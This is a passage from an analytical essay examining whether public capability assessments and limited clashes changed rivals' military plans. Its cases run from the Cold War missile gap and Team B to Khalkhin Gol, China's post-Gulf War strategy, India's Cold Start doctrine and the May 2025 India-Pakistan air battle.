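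Games without a comparison group are even weaker evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI, held over four years. Facilitators saw races between players destabilise the simulated world. The sessions help identify what might go wrong, but they don't isolate the effect of what players knew about one another.

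Randomised games can show that a piece of information changes what people choose in an otherwise identical situation, which no archive can do. But the players face no election, budget or real war, and they decide in hours what a government might argue over for years. These games also simulated crises, whereas most of the supposed effects of publication, such as larger arms budgets or faster AI projects, build up slowly in peacetime.

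The games also omit the steps at which sceptics expect publications to fail. Organisers give each player an estimate of the rival and ask for a decision soon afterwards. A real leader may never see a published assessment, may distrust whoever wrote it, or may prefer what a foreign president said in private. To test the sceptics' claim more closely, organisers could include the assessment among many intelligence reports, news stories and personal messages, then check whether players used it at all.

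## Cold War assessments and how they were misread

Unlike the players in a crisis game, Cold War governments had to judge their rivals' capabilities from boasts, leaks, spies' reports and a few photographs, and they were sometimes badly wrong. For four episodes between 1957 and 1982, enough formerly secret records are now open to compare what people read about a rival with what the rival had.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

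In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and announced the test. On 4 October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in service by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed.

The figure of 500 came from an earlier mistake about bombers. Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, edited by Bird and Bird, explains how Air Force analysts estimated the output of the Moscow factory that built the Bison, a long-range bomber. They worked from its floor space and from the way American aircraft plants speeded up with practice, and they assumed that the Soviets would open a second factory. They also assumed that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, which would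 take about 500 bombers. The official forecast of 1956 was that the Soviets could have 500 within four or five years. A Moscow air show in July 1955, where American attachés counted 28 Bisons, had seemed to confirm this reasoning. (They may have counted some of them twice.)

CIA economists then studied the tail numbers in photographs of Soviet bombers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19. This meant the factory was building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, and the bomber forecast was far too high. But Sputnik was launched before anyone had to reconsider what Moscow wanted, and Air Force Intelligence applied the same figure, 500, to missiles.

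Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. According to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, the agency's analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Greg Thielmann recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that Khrushchev told his son the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

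The historian Tim Naftali, who has studied Soviet records, explains the bluff in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to spend less on conventional forces and invest in missiles that would take years to develop. He feared that the Americans would exploit his weakness in the meantime. He had been boasting since 1957, but this decision made the bluff more necessary. Moscow could check how well the bluff was working because a Soviet spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs had access to the intelligence estimates.

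By February 1960 the Americans had lowered their forecast, but it was still far too high. The table compares it with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had, according to Parkinson and Potter. The American figures come from the September 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, and those for 1962 and 1963 were plans.

| | Official US forecast of Soviet ICBMs | Air Force forecast | Actual Soviet ICBMs | American ICBMs |
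|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 42 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | 126 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | 363 |

The forecasts were secret, but the public heard versions of them. Air Force generals said openly that the Soviets could destroy America's ability to retaliate, and Air Force estimates reached Senator Stuart Symington, who was preparing to run for president. McNamara recalled, in an interview held by the National Security Archive, that Symington passed them to Kennedy, who used them in his 1960 campaign. Kennedy also had access to lower estimates, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the story that officials withheld these from him until he took office.

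The Gaither report, a secret study of deterrence and civil defence by a panel of outside experts, also leaked. The report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), warned that by 1959 a Soviet missile attack might find America's bombers "almost completely vulnerable". Its main conclusions were in the newspapers by December, giving the public a frightening story and the government's critics a list of demands. But Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, compared the report with what he had told a Senate subcommittee a month earlier and concluded in his *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence* (1957) that, with a few exceptions, it contained nothing significant about Soviet capabilities that the senators had not already heard.

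President Eisenhower read the same report and was not persuaded. He had photographs from the U-2 spy plane, which he could not discuss in public. He had also asked an aide to find out what had become of the "bomber gap", and the answer made him suspicious of claims about a new gap.

Analysts should have corrected their forecasts sooner, given how few missiles the Soviets were testing. By August 1958 the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas missile, knew that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for service. He decided that the CIA must be missing tests or hiding them. An investigation found none, and over the following months the CIA came to accept that the forecast was wrong. Officers in the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and missiles, even claimed that the Soviets were concealing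 missiles in barns and monasteries. Both the company and the command stood to gain from a large Soviet force, but sincere analysts also had trouble, because they could not say how long to keep looking for evidence before concluding that there was nothing to find.

The Americans also misunderstood the tests they did see. The first Soviet ICBM, which they called the SS-6, needed enormous launch facilities and used a supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The Soviets put only four into service and waited for a better design. But they kept testing the rocket, and Parkinson and Potter say these tests were the strongest evidence available to the analysts who expected the Soviets to deploy it widely.

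In 1961, satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, provided evidence that the Soviet Union did not lead the United States in missiles. A new estimate on 21 September put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread alarm about a "missile gap", published the estimate's main findings. Kennedy later joked in a taped White House conversation that he was one of the people who had spread the myth.

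A CIA paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), argues that the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight caused the crisis and that the estimates only contributed to it. The CIA had an interest in saying so, but the order of events supports it. Sputnik had already caused alarm before the forecast of 500 missiles. Bird and Bird link the two Soviet successes of 1957 to new or faster funding for about a dozen American strategic weapons programmes.

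### Why the American build-up outlived the error

McNamara recommended expanding the US missile force in the same month that the missile gap officially disappeared. The United States had 122 ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles in mid-1961, and he planned to have 1,137 by mid-1964 and 1,479 a year later. By September 1967, according to his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), the country had 1,000 launchers for the new Minuteman ICBM and 656 launchers on submarines.

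Much of this was already under way. McNamara wanted $8.9 billion for long-range nuclear forces in the 1963 budget, and more than three-quarters of it would pay for decisions made in earlier years.

He also chose the size of the force by counting targets, few of which depended on how many missiles the Soviets had at the time. His list for 1965 contained between 1,200 and 1,700 targets. Of these, 800 were cities, airfields, air defences, naval bases and nuclear facilities, and the rest were missile sites he expected the Soviets to build. Every new silo would add a target, so Soviet construction could justify more American missiles even while the United States was far ahead.

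Uncertainty about the future had a similar effect. The new estimate covered the missiles the Soviets had in 1961, but McNamara was planning for 1965 and 1967. He thought the Soviets would probably have 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964, and noted that the United States would match them even if the Air Force was right and they had 850. As a hedge, he was expanding production to more than 60 Minuteman missiles a month. In 1967 he still held that security required planning for a "worst plausible case".

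The final factor was politics. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569 ICBMs and submarine missiles by 1967, and McNamara proposed 1,887, so the services and their allies in Congress saw his build-up as a cut. Kermit Gordon, the budget director, wrote to Lyndon Johnson in December 1963 that a slower build-up "may now be acceptable to the Congress and the public", which suggests that he thought it had not been before. According to a table attached to *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*, the last few hundred missiles were expected to add little. With 950 Minuteman missiles, the United States could expect to destroy 82% of Soviet industrial capacity. Another 250 would raise that to 89%, and 200 more to 90%.

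Belief in the missile gap probably did its lasting damage early, by speeding up programmes and making it politically hard to argue for a small force. It is much less likely that anyone in 1964 was still buying missiles because they believed the 1957 forecasts.

Albert Wohlstetter, whose work at the RAND Corporation had helped convince people that American bombers were vulnerable, thought critics exaggerated the importance of the episode. Wohlstetter (1974) pointed out that the United States overestimated Soviet deployments for about three years and then underestimated them for far longer. He also argued that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply since its peak in 1956–61, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that inflated threats keep pushing budgets up. But lower spending does not show that the missiles were needed. Minuteman missiles cost less to run than bomber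 fleets, so the United States could have bought more than it needed and still spent less.

### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told an audience in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. In the most important passage, which TIME printed, he said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, American forces could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could hit by striking first.

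Khrushchev was threatening Western access to Berlin, and his threats relied partly on the missiles people thought he had. In a later interview, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric said the speech was meant to influence Moscow over Berlin and to reassure America's allies. Washington also briefed NATO governments in detail, knowing that Soviet agents had penetrated some of them. A later letter, now at the National Library of Medicine and probably by Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief at the time of the speech, gives the intended message as "we know what you have".

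The description was accurate whichever count of US missiles is right, because the Soviets had only a handful of ICBMs. The American Prospect (1994) puts the US total at 185 ICBMs at the time of the speech. McNamara's table lists 42 in mid-1961 and only 126 planned for mid-1962, so 185 looks too high.

Khrushchev did not need Gilpatric's speech to learn that the Americans saw no missile gap. McNamara had told reporters so in February, and Alsop's column had appeared four weeks before the speech. In October, the American government officially and publicly challenged Soviet missile claims. The speech cannot have caused Khrushchev's best-known retreat over Berlin, because he withdrew his deadline for a German peace treaty on 17 October, four days earlier. Alsop's column or private warnings might have influenced him.

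The larger claim is that the speech helped push Khrushchev to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, a decision he took in the spring of 1962. This is worth taking seriously because he had plenty of medium-range missiles but very few ICBMs. The American *National Intelligence Estimate* of September 1961 had noted that most of the Soviet Union's new striking power could reach only Europe and other nearby targets. Medium-range missiles could hit the United States from Cuba, and moving them there was much faster than building a new ICBM force at home.

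But this explains why Soviet inferiority mattered, and the Soviet Union would have been inferior even if Gilpatric had stayed silent. Publication made a difference only if Khrushchev had been relying on the bluff to make up for that weakness. That is plausible, since a leader who can no longer pretend to have missiles has more reason to move real ones. Still, about seven months passed between the speech and the decision to put missiles in Cuba, and the argument rests mostly on motive and timing. A Soviet record from early 1962 that mentioned the speech would be far better evidence.

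Khrushchev also had other reasons. The United States had backed an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and he had reason to expect another. American missiles in Turkey could already reach the Soviet Union. In his memoirs he gave the defence of Cuba as his main purpose, but added that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power. In another part of the interview, published as WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric described the deployment as an important tactical step but not a major strategic one. It is hard to say more than that the speech may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

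### Team B

By the mid-1970s many American hawks believed that intelligence agencies were now underestimating the Soviet Union. They had some grounds for this, because the forecasts of the 1960s had been too low, as Wohlstetter argued, and the Soviets had built a very large missile force.

A board of outside advisers to President Ford proposed that independent experts write a competing estimate. William Colby, the CIA director, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, the experts formed three panels: one on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, one on Soviet air defences, and one on Soviet aims.

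Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, led the third panel, which became the famous one. Its members included retired generals and long-standing critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. According to the minutes of its *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, who did join. Nitze had helped write the Gaither report in 1957, and in 1961 he and other officials, including Gilpatric, gave speeches about American superiority.

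Pipes's panel worked from the CIA's own files, so its complaint was about method. It thought CIA analysts counted weapons carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. The panel considered the weapons alongside Soviet military writings and concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the panel's report with a sympathetic introduction, also criticises the habit of looking at each Soviet weapon in isolation and argues that some of these faults persist today.

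That was a reasonable question to investigate, but the panel was badly designed to answer it. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the Senate Intelligence Committee approved of outside review and found some of the criticisms valid, especially on technical matters. It also found that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. There was no opposing panel of people who thought the CIA was too alarmist. The committee did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

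Later evidence allows some scoring:

- **Bombers.** The report expected the Soviets to have about 500 of their new Backfire bombers by early 1984. They had 235.
- **Submarine detection.** The panel found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that they might have deployed one anyway.
- **Missile accuracy.** After the accuracy panel reported, official estimates generally assumed that Soviet missiles were more accurate than analysts had thought. In 1985 the CIA revised its figure for one of the main missiles, the SS-19, back down.
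- **The economy.** The report described Soviet national income as large and expanding, shortly before a long stagnation.

*Team B*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff's conclusion that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms... proved to be wrong". The panel's claim about Soviet intentions is harder to judge than those criticisms, since governments can want superiority without being able to afford it, and Soviet generals did write about winning a nuclear war. The error about the accuracy of Soviet missiles may have mattered most, because forecasts that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy most American missile silos, like the ones Jimmy Carter saw, depended heavily on how close to a silo a warhead could land.

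The panel's conclusions reached the newspapers in late December 1976, between Carter's election and his inauguration. They did not persuade Carter, who changed his mind only after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Several members took office under Ronald Reagan, when American policy moved much closer to their views. But voters had put Reagan in power, and he already agreed with the panel. The report's contribution was to give his supporters an official-looking document to cite.

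Connecting the leak with a Soviet decision is even harder. Moscow could have learned from it only that suspicion was growing in Washington, which Reagan's election showed much more clearly.

### Soviet Military Power and Moscow's reply

In September 1981 the Pentagon published *Soviet Military Power*, a glossy 99-page booklet of maps, charts and paintings of Soviet weapons. It grew out of secret briefings for NATO defence ministers, who suggested publishing the material. Air & Space Forces Magazine's article *Soviet Military Power* (1981) describes months of work to declassify the material and a simultaneous release in the United States and overseas. The Pentagon wanted to reach sceptical voters, above all in Western Europe, where NATO planned to install new American missiles from 1983.

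The booklet matched the CIA's secret view of the main trend. The agency's report *The Development of Soviet Military Power*, completed in April 1981, found that the Soviets had increased their intercontinental missiles and bombers nearly sixfold since the mid-1960s.

The trouble was that the Pentagon's booklet did not compare Soviet forces with Western ones, as defence analysts complained in the Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon's new book of Soviet military might*. Readers learned that the Soviets had more than 4.8 million people in uniform but not how they would fare against NATO. Weinberger wrote in the booklet of "an unending flow of new weapons systems". New weapons did keep appearing, but in 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on them had barely grown since 1976. The Pentagon conceded in a later edition, held by the Reagan Library, that its illustrations were "not precise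 in every detail". Tom Gervasi, a critic of the Pentagon, reprinted the whole text with corrections in the margins.

Moscow published its own booklet, *Whence the Threat to Peace*, within about four months. NZPA's *Rejoinder to Pentagon*, a news report from January 1982, describes it as 78 glossy pages on the American "war machine" and an apparent attempt to turn West Europeans against the United States. This response shows that the Soviets took the Pentagon's booklet seriously as propaganda, but not whether it affected their military plans.

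American plans did not change much either. Reagan had already asked Congress for large increases in military spending in March 1981, six months before the booklet came out. The booklet may have helped to protect those increases in later years, and White House staff drew on it for notes on Soviet forces.

Even the effect on opinion is doubtful. Less than two weeks after the Pentagon's release, at least a quarter of a million people marched in Bonn against the planned missiles. Most of them had surely made up their minds earlier, so the march does not prove that the booklet failed, and the booklet might have reassured people who already supported the missiles. NATO had decided in 1979 to install them and did so in 1983, after both booklets and despite the protests.

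### How the errors differed

Three mistakes recur in these episodes, and each needs a different remedy.

People misread assessments when they treated a goal or a forecast as an existing force. Khrushchev's claim about mass production encouraged this mistake, as did the Pentagon's later plan to rig the Homing Overlay test. But the Americans also misled themselves. Thielmann points out that they compared the missiles the Soviets *could* build with those the United States *planned* to build. It was January 1960 before the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, gave Congress an estimate of what the Soviets probably would do, and his critics accused him of changing the measure to hide the danger. The simplest protection is to check whether each number describes the present, a plan or a possibility, and to compare only numbers of the same kind.

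Mistaking prototypes for fielded forces is a subtler error, because the evidence is genuine. The Bison bombers flew and the SS-6 worked, but observers wrongly assumed that a working machine would soon become a large force. A 1963 American estimate confirmed that the Soviets had limited the SS-6 to four launchers at one site. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) had warned that the two countries might not use large missiles in the same way, so American experience was an uncertain guide to how quickly the Soviets would deploy them. To avoid this mistake, an analyst has to look for what a real force needs, such as launch sites, crews, fuel and spare parts. But the Soviets deployed their next missiles in large numbers, and analysts who had seen the first forecasts fail may have been too slow to believe the later ones.

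Better counting does much less to stop people from mistaking capability for intent. Team B's panel saw a large arsenal and inferred a plan to win a nuclear war. During the missile gap, analysts often inferred capability from intent instead. They were sure that Moscow wanted to be able to disarm the United States, so they expected it to build the necessary missiles and struggled to believe photographs showing that it had not. Naftali says the Soviet records show that Moscow was not seeking that ability at the time and feared an American attack.

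The Soviets had to make the same kind of guess about the Americans. In his secret draft of September 1961, McNamara told Kennedy to reject any attempt to build a force that could disarm the Soviet Union. He thought such a force was almost certainly impossible to build and that trying might provoke an arms race. A month later Gilpatric publicly described how strong American forces were, but McNamara's reasons for not wanting a disarming first-strike force stayed secret.

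## Limited clashes that changed an adversary's plans

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a battle that could have settled their arguments about bombers and missiles. Other rivals have fought limited clashes, which are confined in place, time and aims. Afterwards they have more evidence than a booklet or a leaked estimate provides.

Fighting is likely to persuade rivals where a report does not. Victory is the kind of costly signal that Fearon thought rivals could believe, because a weak state can't win a battle by bluffing. It is also hard to hide who holds the ground afterwards. A battle tests crews, commanders, radios and supply lines together, whereas a published assessment often covers a single weapon. Burning wreckage is also the sort of vivid evidence that Yarhi-Milo found leaders notice.

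But a clash is a tiny sample. If two equally good air forces fight until six aircraft have gone down, and each loss is equally likely to fall on either side, one of them will lose at least five about 22% of the time. Observers will probably conclude that this side is much weaker. The terrain may also be unlike any that would matter in a larger war, and governments lie about their losses.

Historians also tend to remember the clashes after which one side changed its plans. In 1938 Soviet and Japanese troops fought at Lake Khasan, near the Korean border, and Japan gave way, but less than a year later it fought the Soviets again on a much larger scale.

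### Khalkhin Gol and Japan's turn south

That fight began in May 1939 near the Khalkha River, on the disputed border between Japanese-occupied Manchuria and Soviet-backed Mongolia. In The Diplomat, the historian Stuart Goldman blames a Japanese officer, Tsuji Masanobu, for provoking it. Soviet and Mongolian forces wiped out a Japanese unit of 200 men. Over the next two months, the Japanese army in Manchuria bombed targets deep inside Mongolia and attacked across the border with a division-sized force. In late August, the Soviet commander, Georgy Zhukov, surrounded and destroyed the main Japanese force. More than 100,000 troops took part, and 30,000 to 50,000 were killed or wounded, according to a Royal Australian Air Force summary of Goldman's article. The clash was large but still limited, because neither side declared war and both stopped fighting in September.

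Japanese officers learned that the Red Army could mass tanks, guns and aircraft hundreds of kilometres from a railway and use them together. In the usual account, Japan then gave up expanding north into Soviet territory and turned south. *Nomonhan* (Coox, 1985), a history named after the Japanese term for the battle, links the defeat to that turn, and so to Japan's war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands.

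The timing makes this hard to confirm. Zhukov attacked on 20 August, and three days later Germany, Japan's partner against the Soviet Union, signed a non-aggression pact with Moscow. Japan lost a division in the same fortnight that it lost hope of German help, and the pact, rather than the defeat, brought down the Japanese cabinet.

Japan kept its northern plan after Khalkhin Gol. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Japan sent several hundred thousand more troops to Manchuria and prepared to join the war. Its planners meant to attack only if the Soviets moved about half their Far Eastern divisions west, and the Soviets never moved enough. That condition is the best evidence that Khalkhin Gol mattered, because it suggests the Japanese army no longer expected to beat the Soviets on even roughly equal terms.

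The battle helps to explain why Japan stayed out of Siberia, but oil better explains why it went to war in the south. The United States supplied roughly four-fifths of Japan's oil and cut it off in the summer of 1941. The nearest replacement was in the Dutch East Indies. Washington imposed the embargo after Japanese troops had entered southern Indochina, so the embargo did not start the southward move.

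The battle was also less one-sided than it looked. Kuromiya, in *New Questions on the Battle of Khalkhin Gol (Nomonhan)*, cites later Russian figures of 25,655 Soviet casualties, far more than Moscow acknowledged at the time, against 19,714 on the Japanese side. Zhukov did win, but Japanese planners did not know how many casualties his forces had taken. Kuromiya also suspects that the commander of the Japanese division was a Soviet agent. This is speculation, but if it were true, the battle would have been a poor test of either army.

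### The same army in Finland

On 30 November 1939, less than three months after the fighting in Mongolia ended, the Soviet Union invaded Finland. Finnish troops on skis cut up Soviet columns on narrow forest roads. By March the Soviets had lost about 127,000 dead and missing, roughly five times as many as the Finns. The German General Staff had concluded at the end of December that the Red Army was enormous but no match for a modern, well-led force. In July 1940 Hitler told his generals to prepare to invade the Soviet Union.

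Germany judged the Red Army too early, and on the evidence of an unusual war. In Finland, snow and forest took away most of the advantage that Soviet tanks had had on the open Mongolian steppe. In February 1940 the Soviets brought up more artillery, changed their methods and broke the main Finnish line. After the war they replaced their defence commissar and overhauled training. The earlier Soviet victory at Khalkhin Gol, in Mongolia, might have corrected the German view, but it had attracted little attention in Europe, where war was breaking out in the same weeks.

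The Soviet war in Finland was only one cause of Germany's overconfidence. Stalin had shot or imprisoned much of his officer corps, Nazi leaders already despised Slavs, and in 1940 the German army beat France in six weeks. The Germans were also partly right about Soviet leadership, as the Red Army's huge losses in the summer of 1941 showed.

The Germans' worst error about the Soviet army was underestimating how many divisions it could raise. In August 1941 Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, wrote in his diary that Germany had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. The Finnish war could not have revealed this capacity. An accurate report on Soviet reserves would have been more useful to Germany than anything it saw in Finland.

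### China and the Gulf War

China responded much better to a war between other countries. In early 1991, an American-led coalition used stealth aircraft, precision bombs and satellites to drive Iraq's army, which had many Soviet and Chinese weapons, out of Kuwait in about six weeks.

*Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (Fravel, 2018) examined the nine military strategies that China had adopted since 1949 and classed three as major changes, those of 1956, 1980 and 1993. Scholars usually explain such changes by an urgent threat, a rival's new war plans, new political goals or new technology. Fravel adds that a war between other states may show that the way of fighting has changed, which gives a state whose own forces can't fight that way a strong reason to adopt a new strategy. China does this only when the Communist Party's leaders are united, because otherwise the senior officers who would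 have to carry out the change are caught up in politics.

The 1993 strategy is the best case for this argument because China's leaders thought their region was safer than ever. Days after the Gulf War ended, the Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces, ordered a study of the war. By June 1991 Jiang Zemin, the commission's chairman, was saying that China lagged far behind in weapons. The General Staff told the commission that the war was a reason to reexamine strategy.

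But nothing changed for more than a year, because the party was still divided after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. A party congress settled the main dispute in October 1992, and officers met to discuss strategy that December. On 13 January 1993 Jiang announced that the army would prepare to win local wars "under modern especially high-technology conditions". The army later cut 700,000 soldiers, adopted new operational doctrine and created a new department for buying weapons.

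This is the strongest case of the group by the usual tests of causation, because Chinese documents name the war and the strategy broke with earlier ones. China had already begun preparing for local wars in 1988, so the break was not complete, but the 1988 strategy did not explain how to fight them.

Two doubts remain. Much of the evidence comes from the memoirs and official biographies of Chinese generals, who had reason to present the decision as professional judgement. And wars are so common that almost any new strategy will follow one, whether or not the war caused it. Fravel's comparison with later changes eases the second doubt a little, because the strategy of 2014 followed no great shift in warfare and he classes it as minor. But the wars in Kosovo and Iraq also led to only a minor change, in 2004.

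China learned more from the Gulf War than Germany did from Finland, partly because German officers were looking for an enemy's weakness while Chinese officers were looking for their own. A state risks more by underestimating its enemy, which may lose it a war, than by wrongly thinking it is behind, which wastes money. China's officers also had almost two years to argue about what they had seen. They could still have drawn the wrong lesson, because Iraq's army was badly led, stood in open desert and let the coalition build up for months. Fravel notes that Kosovo offered opposite lessons, that precision weapons were devastating and that simple camouflage could blunt them.

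### American carriers off Taiwan

The 1993 strategy already gave priority to preventing Taiwan's independence. In June 1995 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, gave a political speech at Cornell University after Washington reversed its policy and granted him a visa. China responded by firing six ballistic missiles into waters near Taiwan in July, holding a series of exercises, and launching more missiles near Taiwanese ports before the presidential election of March 1996 (Gunness and Saunders, *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War*, 2022). President Clinton then sent two aircraft carrier groups. According to *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (2000), Washington and Beijing had not been so near a crisis for more than 30 years.

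Neither side fired on the other, so China saw only a display of force. It learned little about American hardware, because it already knew that the United States had carriers. It had misjudged American willingness to use them, a mistake that no published count of ships could have corrected. One senior Chinese official had said that the United States would stay out because it valued Los Angeles more than Taipei.

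Gunness and Saunders say the carriers convinced Chinese leaders that they had to plan for American intervention, and that they raised military budgets to do so. The most specific result was the DF-21D anti-ship ballistic missile, whose origins Andrew Erickson traces in the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile Development* (2013). The American army attaché in Beijing recalled that, after the carriers appeared, a senior Chinese officer told him China would sink them with ballistic missiles. He had not heard the idea from a senior officer before. Technical papers on the subject multiplied from 1996, and research began in 1997, according to a Chinese source. The missile has a range of more than 1,500 kilometres, and China began deploying it in 2010, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *How China Got There First*.

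Erickson also sets out several other causes, and some came earlier:

- **An old preference for missiles on land.** In 1972 a Chinese vice-premier argued that shore-based missiles made a big navy unnecessary.
- **An American example.** Chinese analysts began studying the Pershing II, an American missile whose warhead could steer, in the late 1970s, and published more than 50 articles on it.
- **The Belgrade bombing.** In May 1999 an American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Yugoslavia by mistake. China started a crash programme that month for "assassin's mace" weapons, which pit its strengths against an enemy's weaknesses.

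According to Fravel, General Zhang Wannian proposed assassin's mace weapons during the strategy discussions of December 1992, more than three years before the two carrier groups arrived. The Pentagon's *Report to Congress Pursuant to the FY99 Appropriations Bill* (1999) lists the carriers as only one reason for China's military modernisation, alongside the Gulf War and fear of encirclement. The crisis probably influenced the choice of targets for the new weapons more than the desire to have them. Erickson acknowledges that nobody outside China knows what its leaders ordered as a result.

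No clash prompted the American reaction to China's DF-21D missile. US naval intelligence mentioned the missile publicly in 2004, six years before China deployed it. In 2011 the Pentagon's testing director said the navy urgently needed an imitation of it to test ships' defences. By then, according to an American admiral, China had tested the missile over land, but neither navy had seen it used in battle. Intelligence reports, Chinese journal articles and a few tests were enough to change what the Americans planned to test and build.

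### Kargil, the 2001–02 stand-off and Cold Start

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions on India's side of the line that divides Kashmir. India recaptured most of the heights around Kargil in about two months, without sending its army across the line. Indian leaders concluded that two nuclear powers could fight a limited war, but in the next crisis India's army seemed unable to start one in time.

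On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed militants based in Pakistan and mobilised more troops than at any time since 1971. Ladwig (2008), in *An Overview and Assessment of the Indian Army's Cold Start Strategy*, reports that India's three strike corps, armoured forces designed to drive deep into Pakistan, took nearly three weeks to reach the border, while most of Pakistan's army could be in position within three days. Before the strike corps were ready, Pakistan's president had denounced terrorism on television, and Britain and the United States were urging India to hold back. India withdrew without a battle after ten months, having spent about $2 billion.

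In April 2004 the Indian army announced a new doctrine, known as Cold Start. It would replace the strike corps with eight smaller battle groups, each combining infantry, artillery and tanks. Three to five of them would enter Pakistan within 72 to 96 hours of the order. They would seize strips of land 50 to 80 kilometres deep to bargain with, and stop before Pakistan's leaders felt they had to use nuclear weapons to survive.

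The stand-off plausibly shaped the plan, since each part of it answers a failure that the army had identified, but Ladwig points to other motives. The army's share of the defence budget was falling from about 70% to 47%, and a doctrine that made ground forces useful against Pakistan would help it compete with the air force and navy. Many officers also thought the long delay had let politicians lose their nerve, and wanted to give them less time to do so. The prime minister and the defence minister, by contrast, both said the mobilisation had worked, because it pressed Pakistan and the United States to act against militants.

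That disagreement may be one reason Cold Start remained largely a plan. Ladwig (2007), in *A Cold Start for Hot Wars?*, judged it still experimental, and India did not use it after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. *Two decades of India's Cold Start Doctrine* describes gradual progress since then, including reorganised army corps and better roads and railways near the border. *A year after Operation Sindoor, drones to standoff weapons* (The Indian Express, May 2026) reported that the army was still working towards its battle groups, 22 years after announcing the idea.

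Carnegie India concludes that India's punitive strategies helped motivate Pakistan to develop tactical nuclear weapons, small bombs for use against troops on the battlefield. Pakistan had reason to want them anyway, because India's army is much larger. But if Carnegie India is right, Pakistan changed its arsenal partly in response to a doctrine that existed mostly on paper, before it knew whether India could carry the doctrine out. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivals respond only to what they see in the field.

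### The air battle of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On the night of 6 May India launched Operation Sindoor, striking nine sites it described as terrorist camps. Fighting continued until 10 May. Carnegie Endowment's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025) cites accounts that at least 125 fighter aircraft from the two sides fought at long range on the first night.

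Nobody outside the Indian and Pakistani governments knows how many aircraft they lost. The table lists the main claims, as reported by The Express Tribune's *Indian defence chief admits to fighter jet losses against Pakistan* (2025), India Weekly, Janes, The EurAsian Times' *Rafale Mystery Resolved! India's 35-Jet F4 Upgrade Plan Confirms Single Loss* and Niazi (2026), who writes for a Pakistani think tank.

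| Who made the claim | Indian aircraft lost | Pakistani aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's government | 6 | None |
| Niazi | 7, including 4 French-built Rafales | None |
| India's military | Some, number not given | 6 |
| A security source quoted by the news agency AFP | 3 crashed in India | No figure |
| The Rafale's maker and France's air force chief | 1 Rafale | No figure |
| Chinese state media | Several, shot down by Chinese-made J-10CE fighters | No J-10CEs |

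Each of these sources has a stake in the answer. France and China want to sell their own fighters, the Rafale and the J-10. India took three weeks to admit any loss, and the Carnegie Endowment blames that silence for letting Pakistan's version spread.

The war may have pushed India's and Pakistan's estimates of each other further apart, although fighting is supposed to bring rivals' estimates closer together. Carnegie Endowment says India established complete military dominance, while Niazi says Pakistan's air force put India's into shock. Both accounts draw on real events, since Pakistan did well in the air on the first night and India's missiles later hit Pakistani air bases. If both governments now think they would win the next clash, then by Fearon's reasoning they are further from a bargain than before.

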